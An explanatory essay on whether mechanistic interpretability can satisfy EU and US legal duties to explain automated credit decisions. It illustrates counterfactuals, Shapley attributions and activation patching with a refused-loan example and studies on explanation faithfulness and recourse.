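# Can mechanistic interpretability answer the questions that law and regulators ask about AI decisions?

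## What the law asks, and three ways to explain a model's decision

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computation inside a trained neural network. Researchers try to find out what information the network's internal signals carry and which of its parts turn those signals into an output. A claim about that computation counts as a mechanistic finding when someone has supported it by measuring the network's internal activity or by altering it. The field developed for scientific and safety purposes, largely apart from law. Around the same time, lawmakers gave people a right to some account of the automated decisions that affect them. The European Union did so in its 2016 data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and in the AI Act of 2024. US credit law requires lenders to send rejected applicants an adverse action notice stating the principal reasons for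 the decision. Companies mostly respond to such requirements by describing how a model's output depends on its inputs, without examining the computation in between. It is an open question whether explaining that computation would serve these laws better, or at all.

### One refused loan

Suppose a woman asks a bank for an €8,000 loan. She earns €30,000 a year, debt repayments take 45% of her income, and she missed one payment last year. The bank's model gives her a score of 460. The bank lends only to applicants who score at least 500, so it refuses her within a minute, without any employee reading her file.

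She will want to know why the bank refused her rather than approved her, and what she can contest in the decision, such as a wrong entry or a factor the bank should not have used. A judge hearing her claim must decide whether the refusal was lawful, which may depend on matters she would never think to raise. The bank's supervisor has little interest in her individual case and wants to know how the system works across some hundred thousand applicants. If a year later it emerges that the model had been misreading every bank statement in a certain file format, an investigator will have to find out what went wrong by comparing what the system did with what it should have done.

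All four are asking why, yet a good answer for one of them may be useless to another. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen accounts for this in *The Scientific Image* (1980) by arguing that a why-question always asks why one thing happened rather than some alternative, its contrast, and that the same words can imply different contrasts. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" may mean why Adam and not Eve, why he ate it and did not throw it away, or why an apple and not a pear. The question about the refused loan is ambiguous in the same way. If it means why the bank refused her rather than approving her, the missed payment could be a complete answer. If she is asking why the bank refused her but accepted her neighbour, the missed payment explains nothing unless the neighbour had a clean record. And if she is asking why the bank refused her outright instead of offering her €3,000, the reason may be that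 it doesn't make loans that small, which has nothing to do with her.

Besides the contrast, the asker has some idea of what sort of fact would count as an answer. Van Fraassen calls this relevance and illustrates it with a father who asks his teenage son why the porch light is on. The son replies that the switch is closed and current is reaching the bulb. This is true but rather impudent, because the father wanted to hear something like "we are expecting company". If the two of them had been rewiring the house, the same reply would have been what he needed. A mechanistic finding about a refused loan is the same type of answer as the son's. Much of the disagreement over its legal value depends on whether the person asking wants the reason for the refusal or needs to know how the model produced it.

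### The wording of the European rules

Article 22 of the GDPR gives a person the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" where the decision has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" that person. This is close to a prohibition, but it has three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A bank that relies on contract or consent must still let the applicant reach a human being, put her point of view and "contest the decision".

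The word "explanation" does not appear in that article, but it does appear in recital 71, one of the introductory paragraphs that guide the reading of an EU law but create no duties by themselves. The recital's safeguards include a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment", and one of its examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The closest binding text is Article 15(1)(h), part of the general right of access to one's own data. On request, the bank must disclose that it makes automated decisions of the Article 22 kind and must give "meaningful information about the logic involved", along with "the significance and the envisaged consequences" of the processing for her. The same wording appears in Articles 13 and 14, which cover what a company must tell people without being asked. *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated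 Decision-Making* (Douglas, 2025) treats the three articles together as setting out the GDPR's right to explanation. Whether "logic involved" covers the individual decision was in dispute for years, until the EU's Court of Justice answered the question in its 2025 *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment.

Article 86 of the AI Act is more direct. It applies to high-risk systems, those whose uses the Act singles out for extra duties, if the use is listed in Annex III and is not critical infrastructure. The list includes credit scoring of individuals, hiring, school admissions and the assessment of claims to public benefits. A person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" from the deployer (the organisation that uses the system, here the bank) if it takes a decision based on the system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that she considers harmful to her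 health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's part in reaching the decision and "the main elements of the decision taken".

Article 86 originated in amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023, according to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion published by Austria's social affairs ministry. Neither the Commission's draft nor the Council's position contained a similar provision. Wendehorst and Dorffner regard it as the only individual right in the strict sense in an Act designed mostly as product safety law.

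Wendehorst and Dorffner also explain what Article 86 was meant to add to Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so on a common reading a bank could avoid it by having an employee review each case, even if the employee nearly always followed the machine. Article 86 covers decisions that a human makes on the basis of the output. The Court of Justice then closed much of this gap in a 2023 ruling on SCHUFA, the German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself fall under Article 22 if the lender's decision depends decisively on that score. Wendehorst and Dorffner conclude that this left much less need for a separate right. But since a legislator presumably does not enact a rule with no effect, they read Article 86 as still somewhat wider, covering any use of the output that is by its nature capable of substantially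 influencing the result. Their reading is in slight tension with recital 171 of the Act, which refers to decisions based *mainly* on the output.

Under Article 86(3), the right applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide it elsewhere. The GDPR therefore comes first for a fully automated refusal like the one above, and Article 86 matters most where a loan officer approves the model's recommendation.

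None of these provisions specifies a contrast. "The logic involved" sounds like the supervisor's question about how the system works in general, while "the main elements of the decision taken" sounds much more like the applicant's question. Recital 171 hints at what is relevant, since it calls for an explanation that people can use as a basis for exercising their rights. Wendehorst and Dorffner likewise suppose that an affected person mainly wants to learn the system's role so that she can judge her chances of a legal remedy. But the wording neither requires nor rules out an account of the model's internal computation.

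### What applies in December 2026

The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the AI Omnibus, entered into force. It delayed many of those duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III, the new date is 2 December 2027. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) describes the delayed duties as the "requirements applicable to high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III". A reader could easily assume that Article 86 was delayed too.

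The Digital Omnibus on AI did not defer Article 86 of the AI Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated version of the Act, shows that under Article 113 the Act applies from 2 August 2026, with some stated exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, Section 4 ("Remedies"), which no exception mentions, and the omnibus amends no article between 77 and 95. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an alert from another law firm, also treats the deferral as confined to Chapter III.

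On the text, then, the right has applied since 2 August 2026. Whether our applicant could use it today is much less certain.

Article 86 covers a "high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and that phrase can be read in two ways. Article 6(2), the rule that makes a listed system high-risk, is in Section 1 of Chapter III, which is among the postponed parts. If Article 86 simply points to the list, the right already applies. If it requires a system that the law already classes as high-risk, the right cannot apply to any system before December 2027. Wendehorst and Dorffner wrote before the omnibus and about a different problem, namely listed systems that Article 6(3) exempts because they do not materially influence decisions. They concluded that Article 86 does not cover a system exempt at the provider's level, partly because the article requires a "high-risk" system and not merely a listed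 one, which helps the bank. They also argued, in the applicant's favour, that a deployer should not be able to defeat the right just by asserting that it used a high-risk system in some minor way, because the right would then be worth very little to the people it is for.

Article 111(2) is probably the bigger obstacle. It concerns operators, a term that includes deployers, of high-risk systems that were already on the market before the date on which Chapter III applies. For them "this Regulation" applies only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. The phrase covers the whole Act, apart from its outright prohibitions, and so on its face it covers Article 86 as well. The date itself is not perfectly clear, since different parts of Chapter III have different dates, but for credit scoring the natural reading is 2 December 2027. A recital to the omnibus adds that a system's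 age runs from the first unit of its type and model to reach the EU market. A bank that bought its scoring system in 2025 and never redesigns it could argue that it will never owe anyone an explanation under Article 86. (Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.)

The provisions around Article 86 also weaken it for now. Article 26(11) contains the duty to tell people that a high-risk system played a part in a decision about them. Wendehorst and Dorffner regard this duty as closely linked to the right to explanation, but it is postponed with the rest of Section 3. The right to ask for an explanation therefore applies some sixteen months before the duty that would prompt most people to ask. Article 86 is also missing from the Act's list of infringements that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, so penalties for ignoring it depend on each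 member state's general obligation to punish breaches of the Act. For someone refused a loan this month, the GDPR looks like a much safer basis for seeking an explanation.

The GDPR may change as well. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending it, in the package from which the AI Omnibus was later split off. The part about Article 22 concerns when a company may automate a decision. According to a recital in the Council of the European Union's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February, a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it equally well. That would make the bank's automated refusal easier to justify, but the recital does not address the duty to explain it.

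A less noticed change in the same package bears more directly on explanations. The Commission wanted to treat it as abuse when people use the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Someone who requests the "logic involved" to prepare a discrimination claim might well fit that description. The Council of the European Union's draft removed that wording and would instead require the company to show that the person had an abusive intention, for example because they offered to withdraw a request in return for some benefit.

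None of this was law when the institutions broke for the summer, and Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR were unchanged. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the package, reported on 16 July that a blocking minority led by Germany and Poland had stopped the compromise text in the Council at the end of June, and that the Parliament was still preparing its position (*The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not*, 2026). White & Case, writing after 27 July for business clients with different sympathies, also describes the GDPR amendments as under negotiation.

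### Explaining a decision from the outside

The bank now has to explain its decision to the applicant. Suppose its model is just a formula. Everyone starts with 500 points, gains 3 for each €1,000 of income, loses 2 for each percentage point of income that goes toward debt, and loses 40 for each missed payment. Her score is 500 + 90 − 90 − 40 = 460.

A counterfactual explanation describes how the inputs would have had to differ to change the decision. Without the missed payment, she would have reached 500 and got the loan. She would also have reached 500 if repayments had taken 25% of her income instead of 45%, or if she had earned about €43,340. All three statements are true, but they would lead her to do different things, and the formula doesn't determine which one the bank should send. Anyone who can run the model again on altered applications can find these explanations without seeing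 the formula.

An attribution gives each input a score for its contribution to the output, relative to a reference case. A typical approved borrower earns €40,000, spends 30% of it on debt, has never missed a payment and scores 560. Relative to that borrower, our applicant scores 100 points lower, with 30 points due to income, 30 to debt and 40 to the missed payment. A typical applicant earns €28,000, spends 50% of it on debt, has missed one payment and scores 444. Relative to that person, she scores 16 points higher, with 6 points due to income, 10 to debt and none to the missed payment. Both calculations are correct, but they answer different questions because the reference case serves as van Fraassen's contrast. A bank that reports attributions without naming the reference case has not fully stated which question it is answering.

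If a model's formula only adds and subtracts, such scores can be read directly from it. Most modern models combine their inputs in more complicated ways, so the effect of a missed payment may depend on income. Two standard methods produce scores for these models. Shapley values, which come from game theory, switch the inputs one at a time from the reference case to the actual case and average each input's effect over every possible order of switching. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's behaviour near one case and reports the simple model's weights. Douglas, a biomedical ethicist, objects that these methods only approximate the model's real reasoning and so give no sufficient basis for identifying or overturning an unfair decision. LIME is clearly an approximation, but Shapley values can in principle be calculated exactly. Even exact values, though, describe the effects of inputs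 and may reveal little about how the model arrived at its output. This is a doubt about their faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation accurately describes what the model did.

Douglas concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only when a model is simple enough to follow step by step, such as a small decision tree for loans, and that fully automated decisions should be limited to such models. Douglas assumes that complex models must stay opaque, which researchers in mechanistic interpretability are trying to disprove.

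### Explaining it from the inside

If the bank replaces its formula with a neural network that takes the whole application as input, including the covering letter and bank statements, the code no longer has a line that subtracts 40 points for a missed payment. Whatever the network does with a missed payment is spread among millions or billions of numbers set by training, and it isn't obvious what finding it would mean.

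The standard worked example is about grammar, not credit. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang, Alexandre Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The model continues with "Mary", the indirect object. It gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit, and the researchers subtracted the logit of the wrong name from that of the right one. Over a large set of such sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favour of the right name.

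GPT-2 small processes text in 12 layers. At each word, its internal activity is a list of 768 numbers, and every layer adds to the values in that list. Attention heads do much of this adding, carrying information from earlier words to later ones. Each layer has 12 heads, for a total of 144.

A feature is a pattern in this activity that stands for something recognisable, in this case roughly "this name has already occurred". Features need not match anything in the input data. A credit model that never receives an applicant's age may still use other information in the file to form a pattern that stands for being young, which is one reason lawyers might care about features.

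A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections said to carry out a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues described one with 26 heads. Some of them detect that "John" has occurred twice. Others pass this information to the end of the sentence, where it turns a third group of heads away from "John", and that group copies the remaining name into the output. When the researchers replaced the activity of everything outside the circuit with average values, the 26 heads still produced 87% of the original logit difference. They also found that the information passed along includes both which name was repeated and where it stood in the sentence, and that position had the larger effect, which few people would have guessed from the output.

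The evidence for such claims comes mainly from activation patching: replacing internal activity with activity recorded on another input, to see whether the output changes. It takes two sentences. In the first, John gives the drink and the right answer is "Mary". In the second, Mary gives the drink and the right answer is "John". The researcher runs the model on the first sentence and records what each head does, then runs it on the second and, at one chosen head, overwrites the activity with the recording. If that head matters, the output should move towards "Mary". Researchers usually report the result as a normalised effect:

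effect = (D_patched − D_second) / (D_first − D_second)

Each D is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". If the difference is +3 on the first sentence and −3 on the second, and overwriting one head raises the second to +1.5, the effect is (1.5 + 3) / (3 + 3) = 0.75. Overwriting that head closes three quarters of the gap. An effect of 0 would mean that overwriting the head left the difference unchanged. The effects of different heads don't have to add up to 1, because heads affect one another.

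Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting activity from the second sentence into a run on the first, and the two directions can give different results. The first direction tests whether a component is enough to bring the answer back, and the reverse tests whether the model can do without it. In one such case, Wang and colleagues disabled the main heads that copy the name, and the logit difference fell by only about 5%, because other heads that had been nearly inactive took over the copying. Someone who asked only whether the output would have changed without those heads would have wrongly concluded that they hardly mattered.

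Patching depends on a contrast just as much as counterfactuals and attributions do. Here the contrast is the second sentence, and the result's meaning depends on which sentence is chosen. A sentence with the two names in swapped roles tests why the model answers "Mary" rather than "John". A sentence about three unrelated people tests more broadly how the model keeps track of names at all. In the bank's case, an analyst would have to choose another application to patch from. If the applicant's file scores 460, an approved file scores 540, and copying one feature's activity from the approved file raises her score to 490, the patch closes 30 of the 80 points between them, an effect of 0.375. With a different approved file, the effect might be 0.1.

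Steering is a related technique in which the researcher adds a chosen direction to the model's internal activity to see how the output responds. For example, the researcher might average the activity at the end of many sentences that repeat the first name, subtract the average for sentences that repeat the second name, and add the result, multiplied by some strength, while the model reads a new sentence. If "John" becomes more likely than "Mary", the direction has influence over the answer. But the added activity may be of a kind or strength that no real sentence would produce, so a successful steering experiment shows only that the output *can* respond to a feature. Showing that the feature contributed to the decision somebody is complaining about requires patching, or something like it, on the actual case.

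GPT-2 small is old and tiny by today's standards, and completing one type of sentence is a very different task from assessing a borrower. But the example shows what a mechanistic explanation of the refused loan would have to contain: features active on her file, a circuit leading from them to the score, and interventions showing that the score depended on them, relative to a stated comparison.

People disagree about whether European or American law has any use for a mechanistic explanation of a model's decision. Some think inputs and outputs are enough, because a person can correct, contest or improve her application without knowing anything about the model's internals. Others hold that only the internals show the actual reasons for a decision, and that an explanation built from inputs and outputs may be plausible but misdescribe the process. A third view is that the law requires a justification,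 meaning evidence that the decision rested on grounds the bank was entitled to use, and that no description of a mechanism can supply this by itself. A fourth view is that the applicant, the judge, the supervisor and the investigator are each owed a different answer, and that mechanistic findings belong in only some of those answers.

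## The view that inputs and outputs are enough

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) make the best-known argument for not looking inside the model in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. They give explanations three possible aims: to help a person understand the reasons for a decision, to give her grounds to contest it, and to show her what she would have to change to get a better result from the same model in future. They argue that none of these aims requires explaining the model's internal logic.

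If the bank tells the woman who asked for €8,000 that it would have approved her without the missed payment, she understands why it refused her. If she never missed a payment, she knows which entry to dispute, and if she did, she knows what to avoid before she applies again. The explanation is probably most useful for disputing errors. The GDPR lets people correct inaccurate data about themselves, but Wachter and colleagues read it as not requiring a company to disclose which records most influenced a decision. Without a counterfactual explanation, a person might have to check tens of thousands of entries to find the one that mattered.

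She still doesn't know why the model counts a missed payment so heavily. Wachter and colleagues accept that only a technical explanation would answer this, and that she may want one, but they don't think she needs it to contest the decision. That seems right if she claims the record of the missed payment is false. If the record is correct and she objects to the weight the model gives it, the counterfactual tells her that the missed payment affected the decision but gives her few grounds for arguing that it should have counted less.

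They also had practical reasons for preferring counterfactuals. Networks in 2017 already had more than ten million parameters, while people can hold about seven items in working memory. A law that required companies to explain a model's internal logic to lay people might have prohibited many standard models. Counterfactuals also reveal less about trade secrets and other people's data. The argument about working memory is weaker than it looks, because nobody proposes to explain a network one parameter at a time. The circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small is a summary, and its discoverers could describe what it does in a few sentences. But specialists had to find it, and it explains only how a model completes one kind of sentence.

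Wachter and colleagues argued in 2017 that the GDPR contained no binding right to have an individual decision explained. They proposed that companies provide counterfactuals anyway, for approvals as well as refusals. The Court of Justice has since read the GDPR more generously, though its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment mentions telling people how different data would have changed the result as one acceptable form of explanation.

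### Finding the nearest approved application

There are usually many ways to turn a refusal into an approval, so Wachter and colleagues look for the smallest change that does it. They state this as an optimisation problem:

minimise over x′, while raising λ: λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ an altered one, f the model's score, y′ the score the applicant needs, and d the distance between the two applications. The number λ sets the penalty for missing the target. Our applicant's unchanged file has a distance of 0 but falls 40 points short of 500, so its total in the formula is 1,600λ. The same file without the missed payment reaches 500, so its total is just its distance, which is 1 on the scale described below. At λ = 0.0001, the unchanged file has the lower total, 0.16 against 1. At λ = 0.01, its total is 16, so the altered file has the lower one. The search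 therefore keeps raising λ until the candidate with the lowest total comes close enough to the target.

The distance needs a common scale for euros, percentages and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by how much that input normally varies:

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The median absolute deviation (MAD) for income is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income. Suppose the MAD is €8,000 for income, 10 percentage points for debt repayments and 1 for missed payments. The three changes that would each bring our applicant to 500 then compare as follows.

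| Change | Size of change | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No missed payment | 1 payment | 1 | 1.00 |
| Income of about €43,300 | about €13,300 | €8,000 | 1.67 |
| Debt repayments at 25% of income | 20 points | 10 points | 2.00 |

The missed payment is the nearest change, so that is what the bank would tell her. (At a real bank, most applicants may have missed no payments at all. The MAD would then be zero, the formula would divide by zero, and somebody would have to choose a scale by hand.)

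Adding up absolute differences tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs. If the bank squared the scaled differences before adding them, the nearest approved application would have an income of about €32,980, debt repayments of 41.9% and 0.38 missed payments. That application scores 500, but it is impossible because the number of missed payments must be whole.

Wachter and colleagues had the same problem with real data. They trained a small neural network, with 941 weights, to predict first-year law school grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam results, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search returned races of 0.3 and −1.0, although the data coded race only as 0 for white and 1 for black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned a grade-point average of 8.4 for a student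 who had 2.7. Scaling by the MAD gave much more sensible answers. For example, one student would have needed to be white and to have an exam score of 33.5 instead of 28.

Wachter and colleagues found that the network's predictions depended on race, and they didn't have to interpret any of its weights to do so. Their search uses the weights to calculate how to change the inputs, but nobody has to know what the weights mean. A counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that race affected the prediction, but race may still have mattered if the counterfactual leaves it unchanged. For detecting bias across a whole system, Wachter and colleagues recommend large-scale statistics over explanations of individual decisions.

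### Reasons for refusal in American credit law

American lenders have had to explain credit refusals since 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act required them to send adverse action notices. Regulation B sets out the details. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes two purposes behind this duty. Congress expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions, and it wanted applicants to learn where they fell short so that they could improve their record or correct mistakes in it.

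The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, publishes an official commentary on these notices. Under its *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". But a lender "need not describe how or why a factor adversely affected an applicant". It can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. It must name the real factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see what that has to do with repaying a loan.

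This supports the input-output view about as strongly as a legal text could. The reasons have to be true of the model, but the lender doesn't have to describe the mechanism. However, if a network combines several inputs into an internal feature, an opponent of the view could argue that the feature is a factor "actually considered".

The commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting reasons from a credit score, without requiring any one method. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average among people at or slightly above the passing score, or among all applicants. Suppose people just over our bank's line earn €34,000 on average, spend 41% of it on debt and have missed half a payment. Compared with them, our applicant loses 20 points on missed payments, 12 on income and 8 on debt, which make up the 40 points she lacks. A notice with two reasons would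 list missed payments and income.

Comparing her with all applicants reveals no shortfall, because she does at least as well on every factor as the typical applicant in the earlier example, who scored 444. The bank refused her because her score was below its cutoff, yet this method, which the commentary expressly accepts, produces no reason for the refusal.

The CFPB also once had guidance specifically on machine learning. Circular 2022-03 explained, as Shanklin and colleagues summarise it, that the duty to give accurate reasons applies equally to complex algorithms. Circular 2023-03 covered the use of the bureau's sample forms. The bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025, along with 65 other guidance documents. According to the National Consumer Law Center's page *Federal Agency Interpretation*, the bureau cited a general policy of not issuing guidance and did not question any of the documents'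 conclusions. The duty to send a notice and the official commentary remained in place. A 2026 rule removed the effects test, a basis for challenging neutral lending practices, but did not change the notice duty.

A lender with a complex model therefore has the same obligation as before but less advice on how to meet it. In *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024) read that obligation as excluding any black-box system if nobody can isolate the main factors in its decisions. On that reading, a bank's permission to use a neural network for lending could depend on whether input-level methods count as isolating those factors.

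### Choosing among true explanations

The table above gives three ways our applicant could have reached 500, and there are endless combinations, such as earning €5,000 more and spending 32.5% of her income on debt. Somebody has to decide which ones to tell her about. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), by Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan, is a standard reference for objections to this kind of explanation. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) cites it for the point that lists of reasons assume a person can act on one reason at a time. Our applicant often can't do that. If she changes jobs to earn more, her file will also show a shorter time with her employer, and her score may not rise as promised if the model uses both facts.

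The decision can't be left to the distance formula either, because its result depends on who is in the data. If incomes among the bank's applicants varied more, with a MAD of €15,000, the pay rise would have a distance of 0.89 and would replace the missed payment as the nearest change, even though the applicant and the model were the same.

Attributions have the same problem with the reference case. Shanklin and colleagues think the law helps somewhat. A notice explains why a lender refused someone rather than approving her, and it should point to where she fell short, so they favour comparing her with people who only just passed. But *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) suggests that this still leaves a lot open. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated credit records, trained a model made of many decision trees, and calculated Shapley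 values for 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. They compared each applicant with 50 people who had narrowly passed, drawn at random from that group in one version and chosen for their similarity to the applicant in the other.

Switching between the two comparison groups changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Errors in the trained model mattered much less. When Sudjianto and Burakov kept the comparison group fixed and replaced the model with the true risk formula behind the simulation, the leading reason changed for only about 7%. They also describe one applicant, chosen as an extreme case, who had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of their credit limit. When this applicant was compared with randomly drawn applicants who passed, the delinquency was by far the largest reason. The most similar applicants who passed also had delinquencies but used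 only 27% of their limits, so in that comparison the main reason was credit use. The applicants are simulated, and the share whose leading reason changes might well differ at a real bank, but a careful lender could defend either comparison group.

If several explanations are true, the lender can pick the one that suits it. Shanklin and colleagues cite *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022), by Sebastian Bordt, Michèle Finck and colleagues, for the concern that providers can use this ambiguity to select explanations that are hard to contest. Suppose our bank has wrongly counted a loan that the applicant repaid long ago, and her debt repayments really take 25% of her income. If the bank tells her about the missed payment, she checks it, finds that it's correct and gives up. If it tells her that she would have got the loan with repayments at 25%,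 she sees the mistake at once. A bank that wants to avoid complaints can give the first explanation every time without saying anything false.

Wachter and colleagues anticipated some of this. They recommend giving people several diverse counterfactuals instead of only the nearest. They also suggest an "auditing API", an interface through which applicants or independent auditors could request counterfactuals or calculate their own. They want companies to save the model as it was on the day of the decision. A lender could also promise by contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a certain time, which would protect applicants if the model changed.

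The interface seems the best of these answers because it takes the choice away from the party with an interest in it. Our applicant could enter her real debt figure and see the score rise to 500. But Regulation B's commentary does not require such an interface, and lenders worry that people will game a model they can query freely.

Defenders of input-level explanations can also reply that analysts still have to choose a comparison when they examine the model's internals, since the result of activation patching also depends on which approved file they pick. Multiplicity is a good argument for regulating who chooses the comparison, but a weak one for mechanistic findings.

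### Factors that matter only together

Shapley values are an obvious tool for selecting the reasons in an adverse action notice. Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a way to use them for this, and the company later filed a patent application for the procedure. As Shanklin and colleagues describe it, the lender groups related inputs into factors it can name in a letter, such as credit history. It then calculates the gap between the applicant's score and that of an approved reference profile, uses Shapley values to divide the gap among the factors, and reports the factors with the largest shares.

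Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which this goes wrong. Risk is measured in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of default, so an increase of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds. An applicant has a short credit history and uses a lot of her available credit. Together, these raise the log-odds by 4, but either alone has no effect. She also has a past delinquency, which adds 3, and several recent credit inquiries, which add 2.5.

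In the Shapley calculation, whichever of history and credit use is switched to her value first adds nothing, and the other then adds the full 4. Each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each averages 2. The delinquency still gets 3 and the inquiries 2.5, so a notice with room for two reasons will list the delinquency and the inquiries.

But correcting her credit use alone would remove the whole 4, more than she would gain by correcting either listed factor. Suppose her log-odds are 3.5 above the highest the lender accepts. Correcting only the delinquency or only the inquiries wouldn't get her the loan, though correcting both would. Correcting her credit use would be enough by itself, but if that figure is a reporting error, the notice gives her no reason to check it.

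Shanklin and colleagues show that a lender's ranking also fails if it is based on what correcting each factor alone would achieve. Suppose a penalty of 4 applies if *either* of two factors is bad, and both are bad for one applicant. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so both factors get zero credit, even though together they account for the whole penalty. Shapley values would again give each factor 2. These values are the same whether she needs to fix one factor or both, so she can't tell from a notice based on them which she has to do.

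The dispute is partly about the meaning of "principal reasons". They could be the factors that contributed most to the gap, which favours Shapley values, or the factors that would be most useful for an applicant to know. Regulation B's commentary only forbids leaving out a factor that was a principal reason, so it doesn't settle which meaning applies.

This is a limited problem for the input-output view, because anyone who can run the model on altered applications can discover that credit use and credit history matter only together. With four factors, they need to try only 16 combinations of reference and actual values. The information is lost when a lender reduces those results to one number per factor and then keeps the top two. A mechanistic account would also lose it if reduced to a two-reason letter.

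### Correct reasons that leave people refused

If an explanation is meant to help someone get a different result, researchers can test whether it does. Arunkumar V tested language models' explanations of refusals, using seven rule systems whose decisions a computer can calculate exactly. Four of these control access to computer systems and three cover US benefits (food assistance, public housing and student aid), but none concerns credit.

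In one of the cases, a family applying for public housing has assets over the $100,000 limit and also owns a suitable home. Either fact alone rules it out. The language model Gemma-4-12B, given the rules and the application, explained that the assets were too high. This explanation is true and cites the right regulation, but the family could bring its assets below the limit, apply again and be refused because of the home.

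Arunkumar V calls an explanation recourse-valid if some change to the facts it cites would turn the refusal into an approval, without changing what the person asked for. When a refusal has several independent grounds, citing one is enough only if it shares a fact with all the others. Assets and home ownership have no fact in common, so the explanation had to mention both. This can be worked out from the rules before a language model writes anything. In six of the seven systems, 95% to 100% of refusals with at least two grounds had no single correct ground that gave the person a way to succeed. The exception was a system for GitHub permissions, where all the grounds involve the person's role, so changing the role resolves them all.

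The experiment used 420 refusals, half with several grounds and half with one. Twenty language models wrote explanations, five for each prompt, and Arunkumar V scored 141,750 in total. Another model extracted the facts that each explanation cited, and an exact program checked whether changing them could reverse the decision. On refusals with several grounds, the five frontier models gave recourse-valid explanations 92% to 99% of the time, compared with 44% to 97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters and 23% to 70% for smaller ones. The rates fell as the number of grounds rose, and the frontier models averaged 84% on refusals with four or more.

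Checking that the reasons were true did almost nothing to catch the failures. Arunkumar V measured this on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. When there was a single ground for refusal, correctness predicted recourse well for the smaller models, scoring 0.93, but with several grounds it scored 0.49. Language models asked to judge whether the reasons were correct scored only 0.56 to 0.62, and they rated 84% to 89% of explanations highly. When the judges were asked instead whether acting on the explanation would work, the best scored 0.97 and the weakest only 0.67.

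Even these results come from a lenient test, because recourse validity only requires that *some* change to the cited facts would succeed. Thirteen models also wrote explanations addressed to the person, and Arunkumar V applied the exact changes those explanations proposed. The advice worked in 8% to 56% of cases, depending on the model. The cases are also artificial, with every possible combination of facts equally likely, so they don't show how often real applicants face several grounds at once. The only human check on the extraction was one person's labels for 200 explanations.

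In the main experiment, the models had the complete rules, so nothing about the decision was hidden. The study therefore poses a problem for both sides. Examining a model's internals wouldn't have helped the family, whose problem was an incomplete list of grounds. But the results also show that the American standard, which requires accurate reasons, doesn't guarantee Wachter and colleagues' third aim. Regulation B's commentary recognises that some lenders refuse automatically on certain facts, such as a bankruptcy, and suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help an applicant. A person with five independent grounds for refusal could receive four true reasons, fix all of them and be refused again.

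The remedy also fits the input-output view. Asking the language models to list every rule behind the refusal raised the scores of all 14 open models that had started below 90%, by 14 to 61 percentage points. Three small models that received the complete list of grounds from the exact program averaged 95%. A lender could do the equivalent by running the applicant's corrected file through its model before posting the letter. It could do this with any model it can run, even if it understands little about how the model works inside.

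### When the application is more than a list of numbers

All of these replies assume inputs that people can name and change. Our bank's neural network also takes the covering letter and the bank statements as input, and finding the nearest approved application is a less reliable method for those. Wachter and colleagues point out that computer vision researchers solve nearly the same problem when they look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier label it differently. These changes are often barely visible, and the altered image may not resemble anything a camera would produce. Wachter and colleagues conclude that more research is needed before counterfactuals can reliably explain decisions based on data like this.

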